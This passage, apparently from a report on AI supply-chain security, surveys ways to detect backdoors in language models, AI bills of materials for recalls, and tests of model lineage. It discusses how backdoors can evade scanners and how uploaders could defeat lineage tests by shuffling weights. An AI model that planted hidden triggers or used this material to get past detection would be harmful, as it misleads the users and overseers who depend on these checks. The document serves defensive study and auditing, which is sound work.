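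Researchers have developed tests that don't depend on finding a backdoor's trigger by chance. These tests search for inputs that make the model behave abnormally, examine its weights or its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input), or compare it with its declared parent.

### Searching for the trigger

Trying every possible phrase is hopeless. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion phrases of just two tokens. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by using the model's own memory. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and these Microsoft researchers found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples especially closely. Their scanner works in four steps:

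1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets the model continue the text under 510 different settings.
2. It picks out strings that keep recurring in the results.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and scores each piece. A trigger tends to make the model pay little attention to the question, answer with unusual certainty and depart from its normal answer.
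4. It checks whether any of the ten best candidates really changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner needs the model's files, but it doesn't require further training or a clean copy for comparison. It doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence (88%) and five of six that produced insecure program code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

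The fourth step also limits what the scanner can find, because it has to measure a particular change. For the fixed sentence, the researchers measured how similar the model's answers became, and for insecure code they counted security flaws. A backdoor with a different effect could need a different measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the method may miss some kinds of backdoor and advises against treating it as a "silver bullet".

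Another method, BAIT, searches for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on three of their model families, it found between 43% and 92% of the backdoored models, a lower rate than BAIT's developers had reported. Their own scanner found between 67% and 100% of those in the same families.

Triggers that aren't fixed phrases are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to an obsessive way of talking. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated freely was related to the backdoor. This casts doubt on the assumption that a model will leak its trigger, although the experiment didn't run Microsoft's full scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by their meaning, such as a statement that it is a certain year. They succeeded only with toy backdoors,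 even though they knew what each backdoor did, which a real user would not.

### Testing adapters by behaviour and by weights

Lelle compared two ways of testing an adapter. The behavioural test puts each of about 20 phrases in front of known attacks and measures the share of attacks that get through. Its main score is the share for the most effective phrase minus the average across all phrases. A backdoored adapter let through 100% of attacks with its most effective phrase and 30% on average, for a score of 70 percentage points. A clean adapter scored about 2, and Lelle set the alarm threshold at 2.5.

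Without running the model, the weight test measures how much the adapter changes each part of the base model, and then how unevenly those changes are spread. The table gives its accuracy as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Base model | Behavioural test: poisoned adapters flagged | Behavioural test: clean adapters flagged | Weight test: AUC |
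|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 30 of 30 | 0 of 4 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 6 of 6 | 0 of 1 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 0.56 |

The behavioural test worked on all three base models with the same threshold, but the weight test did not. In the larger Qwen model, the random starting point of each training run affected the weights more than the poison did. The best of the 19 weight measurements Lelle tried there caught only nine of 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold that flagged no clean ones. On Llama, a different measurement perfectly separated three poisoned adapters from three clean ones.

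The right weight threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. A threshold chosen for rank-16 adapters flagged nothing at rank 8 and everything at rank 32, including the clean adapters. Anyone using the weight test would therefore have to train several clean adapters for each base model and rank, and might still find no measurement that separates backdoored adapters from clean ones.

The behavioural test raised no false alarms, but this is weak evidence that it avoids them. Lelle chose the threshold so that it flagged none of the four clean Qwen adapters, so the only real check is the one clean adapter on each of the other models. In a later experiment with a longer list of phrases, a clean adapter on the small Qwen model scored 3.1, above the threshold.

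The test also depends on the choice of phrases. When none of them resembled the trigger, it caught 25 of the 30 poisoned adapters. With a different trigger made mostly of common words, and again no similar phrase on the list, the main score failed to separate poisoned adapters from clean ones. A clean adapter scored 2.9, and three poisoned ones scored between 1.9 and 3.1. Lelle's adapters were also easier to test because they could give only two answers, which made the harmful one obvious, while a chatbot can misbehave in far more ways.

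*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that tries to identify the trigger itself from a model's weights. It doesn't require running the model, test inputs, or a collection of known backdoored models to learn from. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the method's top candidate was a token from the trigger. But it failed on models that Khilar had trained to resist it, so a clean result is only weak evidence that a skilled attacker hasn't planted a backdoor.

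### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest organised effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, which began in 2020 under IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The programme started with image classifiers and later added language models.

Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), is consistent with Lelle on weight analysis. The method was fast and did best on small models when the teams had other models for reference, but became much less effective on large ones. Searching for triggers took more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach. BAIT won both rounds on large language models.

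In one of those rounds, where the triggers worked more than 95% of the time, the best detectors from four teams all reached an AUC of 1.0. The evaluators then tested the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Detectors in an earlier round on question-answering models did much better, with a median loss of less than 0.05.

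This weakness matters especially for inherited backdoors, because clean fine-tuning often weakens a backdoor without removing it. A descendant may still misbehave often enough to be dangerous but too rarely for a detector to flag it. Microsoft scanned its test models right after poisoning them, with no clean training in between, so its results don't show whether the scanner would find a weakened backdoor. Users who suspect an inherited backdoor should scan the ancestor, where the backdoor is probably strongest, as well as the model they plan to use.

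TrojAI also showed why detectors flag clean models. A model can accidentally learn a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, and an input that exploits the shortcut can work much like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans. Flagging one is a false alarm as evidence of an attack, but it may still reveal a fault worth fixing. Detectors also tended to overfit to each round's models, and changes in training settings such as the learning rate could interfere with detection.

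### Examining activations

A user with the weights can record a model's activations and train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish normal inputs from ones that activate the backdoor. The TrojAI evaluators did this for the backdoors in 40 language models. With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, the probes had an average AUC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 when the harmful output came right after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when the output could come anywhere later.

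*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports nearly perfect separation in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights whose triggers make them switch from English to French or German.

These results sound better than Microsoft's, but the task was easier. The researchers already had the triggers and used them to find the differences in activations. The scores also measure how well the method recognises triggered inputs, not how well it picks out backdoored models from a collection.

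*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work on deliberately backdoored models in which probes exceeded an AUC of 0.99, even when their training examples did not include the trigger. A probe like this may be most useful as a monitor while the model is running, because it can raise an alarm when someone uses the trigger without having to find it in advance. The user still has to set a threshold, and at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a monitor that checks a million harmless requests a day would raise 1,000 false alarms.

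### Comparing a model with its parent

A user who has both a model and its declared parent can run them on the same inputs and look for differences that the advertised fine-tuning doesn't explain. *Activation-matched Finetuning* compares models to score how unusual the suspect model's activations are. When the researchers applied this method to the 512 freely generated texts, the one related to the backdoor stood out clearly. That text did not contain the trigger, but it would have given an investigator a subject to explore. The test covered one backdoor in one model, so it doesn't establish a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

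Comparing a model with its parent can reveal a backdoor that someone added in the last step, but it is poorly suited to finding an inherited one. If the parent has the same backdoor, both models react to the trigger and the comparison may show no difference. A user would have to repeat the comparison at every step up the chain, and the original base model would still need a different test because it has no parent. The method also assumes that the declared parent is the real one.

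### How many alarms would be real

Backdoored models are probably rare, and this makes even a good detector hard to use on a large collection. Suppose that one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In 10,000 models, it would raise on average 0.95 real alarms and about 100 false ones:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 99.99) ≈ 0.0094

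About one alarm in 106 would be real. The next table applies the same rates to all the public models on Hugging Face in late November 2026 and to 300 heavily used base models:

| | Whole hub | 300 base models |
|---|---|---|
| Models scanned | 3,273,389 | 300 |
| Backdoored models expected | 327 | 0.03 |
| Backdoored models caught | 311 | 0.03 |
| False alarms | 32,731 | 3 |

If an analyst needed a day for each alarm, checking the whole hub's alarms would take about 150 working years, while checking those from the 300 base models would take three days. Because so many models descend from a few ancestors, checking the base models would also protect far more users than spending the same time on randomly chosen models.

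An alarm on a base model is more trustworthy only if backdoors are more common in base models than in other models. They may be, because attackers have good reason to prefer popular models. If one of the 300 base models had a backdoor, about one alarm in four would be real.

A second test can also help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, about 47% of the models that failed both would have a backdoor, even if only one in 10,000 models had one overall. But real tests may well share mistakes, since an accidental shortcut in a model could cause errors in both.

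Some alarms are also easier to check than others. Microsoft's scanner produces a candidate trigger that an analyst can test in minutes, whereas a suspicious weight statistic gives the analyst nothing to test. Scanning a whole hub is therefore more realistic with detectors that recover triggers, provided that computing power is cheap enough to run them millions of times.

The 1% false-alarm rate in this example is an assumption, and the published tests are too small to confirm it. A detector would have to check about 300 clean models without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below 1%, but Microsoft's test used 13.

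### What a clean result means

A clean result is evidence only about the kinds of backdoor that a test can find. Suppose the detector in the example passes a model. If it catches 95% of every kind of backdoor, the chance that the model has one falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200,000. If half of all backdoors are of a kind it can't detect, and it catches 95% of the rest, the chance falls only to about 1 in 19,000.

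The second case is more realistic, because most of these tests used a fixed phrase as the trigger. *You Are the Trigger* cites work on backdoors that respond to several short strings spread over a conversation, and on others triggered by fine-tuning the model. A base model with the latter kind could pass a behavioural test and misbehave only after a user had fine-tuned it, so the finished model still needs testing even if its base model has been scanned.

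## AI bills of materials

When someone finds a backdoor in a popular base model, every company that uses a model derived from it has to work out which of its products are at risk. Many companies will have no list of the models they use, let alone of the models those were derived from. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system, including how they relate to each other.

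The bill of materials came to software from manufacturing, and then to AI from software. *ALOHA* (D'Avino, Nocera et al., 2025) compares a software bill of materials (SBOM) to a carmaker's parts list, which lets the company recall every car with a faulty part. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends an SBOM to cover models and datasets as well as programs.

Several other records and checks overlap with an AIBOM, but they have different uses in a recall:

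| | What it is | Use in a recall |
|---|---|---|
| AIBOM | A list of components that software can search | Finds the products that contain a component |
| Model card | A description for people to read | May name the parent model |
| Signature | Proof that files haven't changed since someone signed them | Confirms which exact files a product contains |
| Safety test | A measurement of how a model behaves | May show whether a product misbehaves |

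Much of the information in an AIBOM can come from the model card. But a program can search thousands of AIBOMs for one component, while a person has to read model cards one by one.

### What the G7 agencies recommend

On 12 May 2026, the cyber security agencies of the G7 countries published *Software Bill of Materials for AI: Minimum Elements*, which sets out what an AIBOM should contain. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group sorts the elements into seven clusters:

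| Cluster | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the AIBOM, when and with which tool |
| System-level properties | 9 | The system's components, producer and data flow |
| Models | 13 | Name, identifier, version, description, hash |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Name, identifier, hash, provenance |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, known vulnerabilities |
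| Key performance indicators | 2 | Robustness scores, uptime |

These add up to 50, which matches the count in *G7 SBOM for AI* (2026), a machine-readable version of the list. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, incorrectly gives the total as 48.

The list has no separate element for a model's parent. Suppliers can name the parent under "Model description", which covers a model's capabilities, limitations and lineage. The working group's example of lineage is the earlier model that someone fine-tuned or distilled. Including distillation is useful because Hugging Face has no category for it. But descriptions are usually free text, so one supplier might write "based on Llama" while another gives the exact repository and commit, and a search program can rely only on the second. Suppliers can also record the parent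 in the metadata cluster under "SBOM dependency relationship", which covers software that is "largely derived" from other software.

Datasets are described in more detail. Each has its own identifier and hash, and "Dataset provenance" covers where the data came from and how it was collected, cleaned and labelled. For synthetic data, it also covers how the data was generated, so a careful supplier could name the model that produced the text.

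The "Model hash value" element can be a hash of the weights, the model file or "other model related artifacts", so two suppliers could use the same model but record different values because they hashed different files. To be useful in a recall, an AIBOM needs to name the hashed file next to the hash.

The elements are voluntary. The working group warns that an AIBOM is not enough by itself and that organisations need to connect it to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

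### How SPDX and CycloneDX record the same facts

The G7 list describes what to record but does not specify a file format. The two common formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP. CycloneDX added fields for AI in 2023 with version 1.5, and SPDX did so in April 2024 with version 3.0.

| Fact | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| The system contains a model and a dataset | A separate entry for each, with its own set of fields | Components of the types `machine-learning-model` and `data` |
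| The model learned from the dataset | A `trainedOn` relationship between the two entries | A list of datasets inside the model's entry |
| The model has a parent | A `descendantOf` relationship | A `pedigree` section that lists `ancestors` |
| The file has a certain hash | An integrity entry for the file | A `hashes` list |

Either format can record a complete chain from a product back to its original base model, but getting people to fill in the entries is harder. The group that designed the SPDX fields considered 103 candidates and kept 36, most of them optional, because it prioritized adoption over completeness (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025, *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*).

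### A recall, step by step

Imagine that researchers find a backdoor in a base model called Heron. They publish the name of its repository, the affected commit and the hashes of its weight files. An insurance company has an AIBOM for each of its AI products, and its security team searches them all for Heron. Six products have some connection to it:

| Product | Connection to Heron | Does the search find it? |
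|---|---|---|
| Customer chatbot | Runs Heron itself | Yes, by its hash |
| Claims sorter | Runs Heron with an adapter | Yes, because the product contains both |
| Contract reader | Runs a quantized copy of a merge that includes a fine-tune of Heron | Only if the AIBOM has every link |
| Letter writer | Runs a fine-tune whose publisher named no parent | No |
| Fraud checker | Runs a different model, trained on text that Heron generated | Only if the dataset's entry names Heron |
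| Translator | Uses a supplier's model over the internet | Only if the supplier shares its records |

The search takes minutes for the first two products. Without AIBOMs, the team would have to ask every developer which models they used, including developers who have since left.

The contract reader is harder because hashes identify only exact copies. Fine-tuning, merging and quantizing all produce new files with new hashes, so the team can reach Heron only by following the recorded parents. The contract reader is three links away: from the quantized copy to the merge, from the merge to the fine-tune, and from the fine-tune to Heron. If there is a probability of 0.7 that any one link is on record, and the gaps are random, the chance of a complete chain is

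0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

or about 34%. A company with 20 products like this would expect to find about seven and miss 13. To find 95% of them, it would need about 98.3% of the links on record. The company can improve its odds by doing its own work carefully. If it made the quantized copy itself, it can record that link with certainty, and the chance of a complete chain rises to 49%.

The fraud checker is probably at lower risk than the others, because hidden traits pass mainly between models with the same base. The team would still want to know about it so they could test it.

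The letter writer is the most worrying case, because the team may conclude that it is safe. *Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies updated in July 2026, encourages this kind of reasoning for software in general, saying that if an SBOM doesn't list a vulnerable component, the recipient should be able to conclude that the vulnerability doesn't affect them. That works only if the list is complete, and for the parents of open models it often isn't.

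As a partial remedy, CISA says that whoever writes an SBOM should state whether missing information is unknown to them or deliberately withheld. If the letter writer's AIBOM listed its parent as "unknown", the team would know to test it. A well-run recall therefore ends with one list of products that descend from Heron and another of products that nobody can clear.

A company that follows only the general guidance could leave out most parent models, because CISA now defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate. Heron is a dependency of the claims sorter's adapter, which can't run without it, but a full fine-tune runs without its parent, so the parent isn't a dependency. The G7's wording is better for tracing models because it includes derivation.

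An AIBOM can help a company find the affected products, but it can't show whether the backdoor survived in each one. The company still has to test or replace the models in those products, and it can start with the most important ones.

### How complete generated AIBOMs are

Several programs can create AIBOMs automatically. OWASP offers one that takes the name of a Hugging Face model, gathers what it can from the repository and writes a CycloneDX file with a completeness score out of 100. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) tested it on 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. The average score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7.

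Even those scores are flattering. The lowest was 46.6, because the program can fill in many fields for any model at all, such as the file format, a serial number and a link to the repository. The average model scored less than eight points above that minimum. Coverage was much worse for information that a publisher has to supply:

| Field | AIBOMs that include it |
|---|---|
| Model's name, version and identifier | 100% |
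| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a source-code repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

Almost every AIBOM contained a description, but only 211 of the descriptions were more than placeholder text.

Erfan and colleagues didn't count fields for a parent model or a hash, so their study doesn't measure how well these AIBOMs would work in a recall. A model could score well and still be impossible to trace. Many of the 269 models with the top score were GGUF versions of well-known models, for which the parent is perhaps the most important thing to record.

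Some fields are empty because the program misses information that publishers provide. The fields for intended use, performance metrics and training information were empty in all 97,940 AIBOMs, but D'Avino and colleagues found 1,118 sections titled "Training Data" and 482 titled "Metrics" in the model cards of the 10,000 most downloaded models. Few publishers follow Hugging Face's template closely, so a program that looks for one heading will miss the same information under another. Better software should therefore fill some of the gaps, but it can't recover information that publishers never wrote down. Rajbahadur and colleagues report that, at one multinational software company, automated methods could fill in 40% of the fields for other organisations' models.

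A developer who creates the AIBOM during training has much more information available. *AIGen* (2026) describes a program that collects records from a training run and uses a language model to summarise them. In a test on eight open-source projects, it filled in 124 fields, and its developers rated 59% of them perfect and another 32% good. Eight projects are too few to show how well it would work elsewhere, and the language model sometimes invented information. In a recall, an invented parent is worse than a blank field because it misdirects the search and gives nobody a reason to check.

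### The case for AIBOMs and the objections to it

Friedman, who formerly led the US government's efforts to promote SBOMs, and Leiserson argue that companies can't manage the risks in AI supply chains without AIBOMs. Their most practical argument is about recalls, since a company that knows its components can respond quickly when one turns out to be flawed. Their economic argument is that suppliers would have a reason to choose better components if they had to list them. At present, a buyer can't easily tell whether a product was built from carefully chosen models or from whatever was available.

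People who work with AI systems agree that current records are poor. Rajbahadur and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, including a healthcare software executive who called traceability "a general mystery across the industry". A startup engineer said that startups usually give documentation a low priority and later lose a lot of time because it is missing.

However, Friedman and Leiserson cite no incident in which an AIBOM helped anyone find an affected product. The case for AIBOMs rests mainly on experience with ordinary software and on reasoning like that in the Heron example.

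#### Suppliers write their own AIBOMs

A careless or dishonest supplier can produce an inaccurate AIBOM. Signing the file doesn't solve this, and CISA treats the accuracy of an SBOM as a separate matter. Friedman and Leiserson rely on the law instead. If a customer discovers that a product differs from its AIBOM, the supplier may be in breach of contract, and a supplier to the US government could also face penalties for false claims. These legal risks should make companies more careful, but they don't deter a volunteer on Hugging Face who has no contract with anyone.

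Automatic records are a better option for new models. *AIBoMGen* (2026) argues that nobody can guarantee the accuracy of model cards because their creators write them by hand. Its system produces a signed AIBOM during training, with hashes of the files involved. That could make the entry for a parent model reliable, but only if developers train the new model on such a system.

#### Developers often keep their datasets secret

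Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so the fields that matter most for security will often be empty for the most widely used models. They would still keep those fields and have suppliers mark each gap as a "known unknown", hoping that visible gaps will pressure suppliers to disclose more.

A marked gap helps a buyer compare products and decide which ones to test, but it won't help anyone find the models trained on a poisoned dataset. To find them, a buyer could ask the supplier to search its private records and answer yes or no. Friedman and Leiserson similarly suggest that a European company that wants to avoid data collected outside privacy laws could accept a certificate or an outside assessment without seeing the details.

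#### No entry reveals a backdoor

An AIBOM for Heron would have looked normal the day before researchers found the backdoor. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge this limitation, writing that AIBOMs "do not, in and of themselves, significantly improve customer supply chain security". AIBOMs are useful after someone has found a flaw, when others need to know whether it affects them.

An AIBOM is therefore only as useful as the tests and investigations that find flaws, and these rarely catch backdoors in weights today. AIBOMs are more useful for problems that are easier to find. For example, a company with good AIBOMs could search them by hash or account name for the malicious GGUF files that Düzgün found, and know within minutes whether any of its products contained one.

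AIBOMs are also less useful for systems that change while they run. An agent may connect to new tools or data sources after its maker has written the AIBOM, and Friedman and Leiserson accept that such a list can't capture how the system behaves at a given moment.

#### Few buyers ask for them

*SBOM Challenges for Developers* (2025) cites a 2022 Linux Foundation survey of 412 organisations, in which 76% were working on adopting SBOMs, although the value to customers remained unclear. It also cites a study that found few SBOMs in open-source projects on GitHub. Few of the model users in Ajibode and colleagues' survey considered disclosure of the base model critical, which suggests that buyers of AI products may not be keen on AI bills of materials either.

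Friedman and Leiserson think governments and large customers should create demand for AIBOMs gradually. If they all required AIBOMs now, each might ask for something different, and suppliers would have to prepare the same information many times. Friedman and Leiserson recommend starting with contracts that require suppliers to keep an inventory of their AI components and answer questions about it. The payment card industry already has a similar rule for software. They admit that customers would have to take the supplier's word for what the inventory contains.

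Meanwhile, a working group of companies, researchers and officials would agree on what every AIBOM must include. Friedman and Leiserson don't think the G7 list can serve as that standard, because it is voluntary and some elements, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for suppliers to fill in consistently. Their own starting list has 21 fields and gives lineage its own field for both models and datasets, which is a clear improvement for recalls on the G7's "Model description". Under their draft law, officials would have 540 days to settle the list and another 180 to write it into government contracts, so the first compulsory AIBOMs would arrive about two years after the law passed.

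### What the law requires

Several laws already require records of software or AI components, but none of the following asks for an AIBOM by name:

| Law or policy | Requirement | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation for high-risk AI systems | Original start date of 2 August 2026 for most such systems |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | An SBOM for products with digital elements | Applies in full from 11 December 2027 |
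| US medical device law | An SBOM for devices that count as "cyber devices" | In effect since March 2023 |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Records of supply chain checks, which may include an SBOM | In effect since 17 March 2025 |
| US federal procurement | No uniform requirement; agencies decide according to risk | Since January 2026 |

The AI Act comes closest to requiring an AIBOM. Annex IV requires descriptions of a high-risk system's software components, training methods, datasets and the origin of the data. An AIBOM could supply much of this. Rajbahadur and colleagues examined 14 kinds of information that the Act requires for registering or testing high-risk systems, and found that SPDX could represent all but the list of parties involved in testing. The start date for these duties is less certain than the table suggests, because the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025.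 A law firm's briefing from June 2026, Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), still described them as binding "once in effect".

US rules for most federal suppliers loosened in January 2026, when the White House budget office stopped requiring them to attest to their security practices and left agencies to set their own requirements, as Morgan Lewis explains. Under the earlier policy, agencies could also ask for SBOMs. Some programmes remain strict. For example, contractors for Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system, will need detailed bills of materials that cover their whole supply chain, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025).

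The Cyber Resilience Act will apply to far more companies, but it may do little to help someone trace a backdoor. Before its adoption, BSI (2024), Germany's cyber security agency, explained that manufacturers would have to use their SBOMs internally and give them to the authorities on request, but would not have to publish them. A customer conducting a recall might therefore never see one. The Act also requires an SBOM to cover at least a product's top-level dependencies, so a manufacturer could probably comply by listing the model it downloaded and none of that model's ancestors.

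## Checking a declared lineage against the weights

In the recall example, the insurance company's letter-writing model descended from the backdoored Heron model, but its publisher hadn't named a parent model. The security team could still find the connection by comparing the two models, because a model's weights and answers keep traces of its origin.

The team might want to know whether the models are related, which came first, and whether anyone mixed in other models. Researchers can answer the first question much more reliably than the other two.

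A model's brand and settings don't establish its lineage. Cisco (2026) notes that some of Nvidia's Nemotron models descend from Alibaba's Qwen, while others started from Meta's Llama or Nvidia's own base models. Many laboratories also use the same building blocks, so a config file can describe a model's design without showing whether someone copied the weights. Cisco makes this point in presenting its own lineage-checking tool.

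### Comparing weights

Developers who train a model from scratch start with random weights, so two models trained separately end up with very different weights. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's finished weights and usually changes them only slightly. Cosine similarity is a simple way to compare two models' weights. It is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compared a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B with the original and got 0.998. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

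To decide how much similarity is too much for coincidence, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use a peculiarity of neural networks. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, and their order is arbitrary. If someone reorders the units and rearranges the connected weights to match, the model works exactly as before. A fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order, but two separately trained models have no reason to share one. The basic test has three steps:

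1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of one model, measure the similarity again, and repeat this 99 times.
3. Count how many of the shuffled versions are at least as similar as the original.

If the models are independent, the original order is one of 100 equally likely orders, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of giving the best match. That chance is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models were independent. A faster version pairs each unit with its closest counterpart in the other model and checks whether the paired units are in the same positions, which can produce far smaller p-values.

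Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models that share Llama-7B's design. The p-values were negligible for all 69 related pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, was made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The researchers also trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random starting weights. The faster tests gave p-values between 0.12 and 0.82 for this pair, so similar training did not produce a false match.

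A dishonest uploader could defeat these tests by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues designed another test that compares two sets of weights whose units must be shuffled together. It gives no exact p-values, but it still works after shuffling and on models of different designs. It also identified which layers Meta had probably kept when it cut Llama 3.1-8B down to make Llama 3.2-3B.

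*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) undoes any shuffling of the weights before comparing them. It perfectly separated 60 related pairs of models from 90 unrelated ones. The test included models with up to 5.5 trillion tokens of further training. In one part of it, 16 models derived from Llama 2 all scored above 96%, while 16 independent models scored below 1%.

Such checks can also be quick and read only a small part of each model. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool uses the positions listed in a safetensors header to fetch small samples from the same places in every model. For a 7-billion-weight model, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes. The tool picked the right parent for all 13 models in its main test and raised no false alarms in 107 unrelated pairs. With so few pairs, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

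### Comparing outputs

If a company offers a model only over the internet, outsiders can't see its weights, but they can compare its answers with those of a suspected parent. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, because they have learned the same language and many of the same facts. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) therefore also measures how often the company's model agrees with control models, which are models that are not its ancestors.

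Suppose the team gives the letter writer, Heron and three control models the same 1,000 unfinished sentences, and records the next token each model chooses. The letter writer agrees with Heron 420 times and with the controls 310, 290 and 250 times. Heron leads the closest control by 11 percentage points. Random variation in the choice of sentences would typically shift this difference by about 2.1 points:

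√(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 1,000 + 0.31 × 0.69 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.021

The lead is about five times that large, and the probability of such a lead by chance is less than one in a million. If the closest control had agreed 405 times, the probability would be about 25%, and the team could conclude nothing. (The full method also corrects for making several comparisons.)

A tiny p-value here means only that the letter writer really resembles Heron more than it resembles the controls. The resemblance could come from descent, but it could also come from similar training data, especially if Heron specialises in letters and the controls don't. The result is therefore weaker evidence of descent than a p-value from shuffled hidden units.

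Nikolić and colleagues tested their method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with up to 4 billion weights each. Between 90% and 95% of the parents it named were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true parent–child links. On the larger set of models, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of links found from 56% to 77% but lowered the share of correct answers from 95% to 92%, because the test began to pick up similarities unrelated to descent.

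The method also works poorly when the two models receive their questions in different formats. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tested it on 770 pairs of models. The method's AUC was 0.988 when every model received plain text, but fell to 0.556, barely better than guessing, when the chat models were queried through their usual chat templates. Most public services use a chat template, so the second figure is more relevant to closed models.

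Their own method, Stemma, uses multiple-choice questions so that differences in wording don't affect the comparison. It looks for 40 questions on which the source model consistently picks a wrong answer that an unrelated model seldom picks, then checks whether the suspect model makes the same mistakes. In one example, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct matched its parent on 39 of the 40 questions. Qwen3-1.7B, from the same company but a different base model, matched on 10, the number expected from random guessing among four options.

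Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Suppose a company has 200 models of unknown origin and ten of them descend from Heron. At those rates, the test would find about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about two others. The company could check those 11 or so models by hand. However, the tester needs the probabilities that the suspected ancestor gives to each answer, so the test works best when that ancestor is an open model.

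### Finding the parent

Two fine-tunes of the same base model are related, but neither is the other's parent. The independence tests can't distinguish this case from a model and its own fine-tune, but distances between weights can help. Changes from separate training runs are usually nearly perpendicular. If fine-tuning moved one model 3 units from the base and another 4 units, the two fine-tunes would therefore be about 5 units apart (√(3² + 4²)), and each would be closer to the base than to the other.

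This rule fails when someone trains several versions of a model with slightly different settings, because the versions can be closer to one another than to their parent. The distance between two models is also the same in both directions, so it can't show which came first.

Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, examined more than 400,000 recorded parent-child links on Hugging Face. The parent had the earlier date in 99.73% of them, and 99.41% of quantized models had no children. Their program therefore looks for parents among earlier uploads and never names a quantized copy as a parent. It also uses the dates to distinguish a batch of sibling models from successive snapshots of one training run.

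They tested the program on three families with recorded links:

| Family | Correct parents, Horwitz and colleagues | Correct parents, earlier weight-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 78.9% | 32.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80.4% | 19.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 85.1% | 50.5% |

The models in this test had documented parents, and undocumented models may be harder to place. But the program searched within one family at a time, so even its wrong answers were related models. Such an error matters little if the flaw is in the family's original model, though it matters a lot if the flaw is in an intermediate fine-tune.

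Of 33,870 source models that Horwitz and colleagues identified, 1,612 had been deleted, and more than 3,000 links led to one missing version of Stable Diffusion. A model can't be compared with a deleted parent unless someone kept a copy or a sample of the parent's weights. Bin Adil and Aamir's samples take up about 1.5 megabytes per model, so a hub could easily keep one for every model it removes.

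### Finding what went into a merge

The weights of a merge also contain evidence of which models were combined and in what proportions. Suppose a base model has two weights, 0.20 and 0.50. One fine-tune raised the first weight to 0.30, and another raised the second to 0.60. If a merge has weights of 0.27 and 0.53, it contains 70% of the first fine-tune's change and 30% of the second's.

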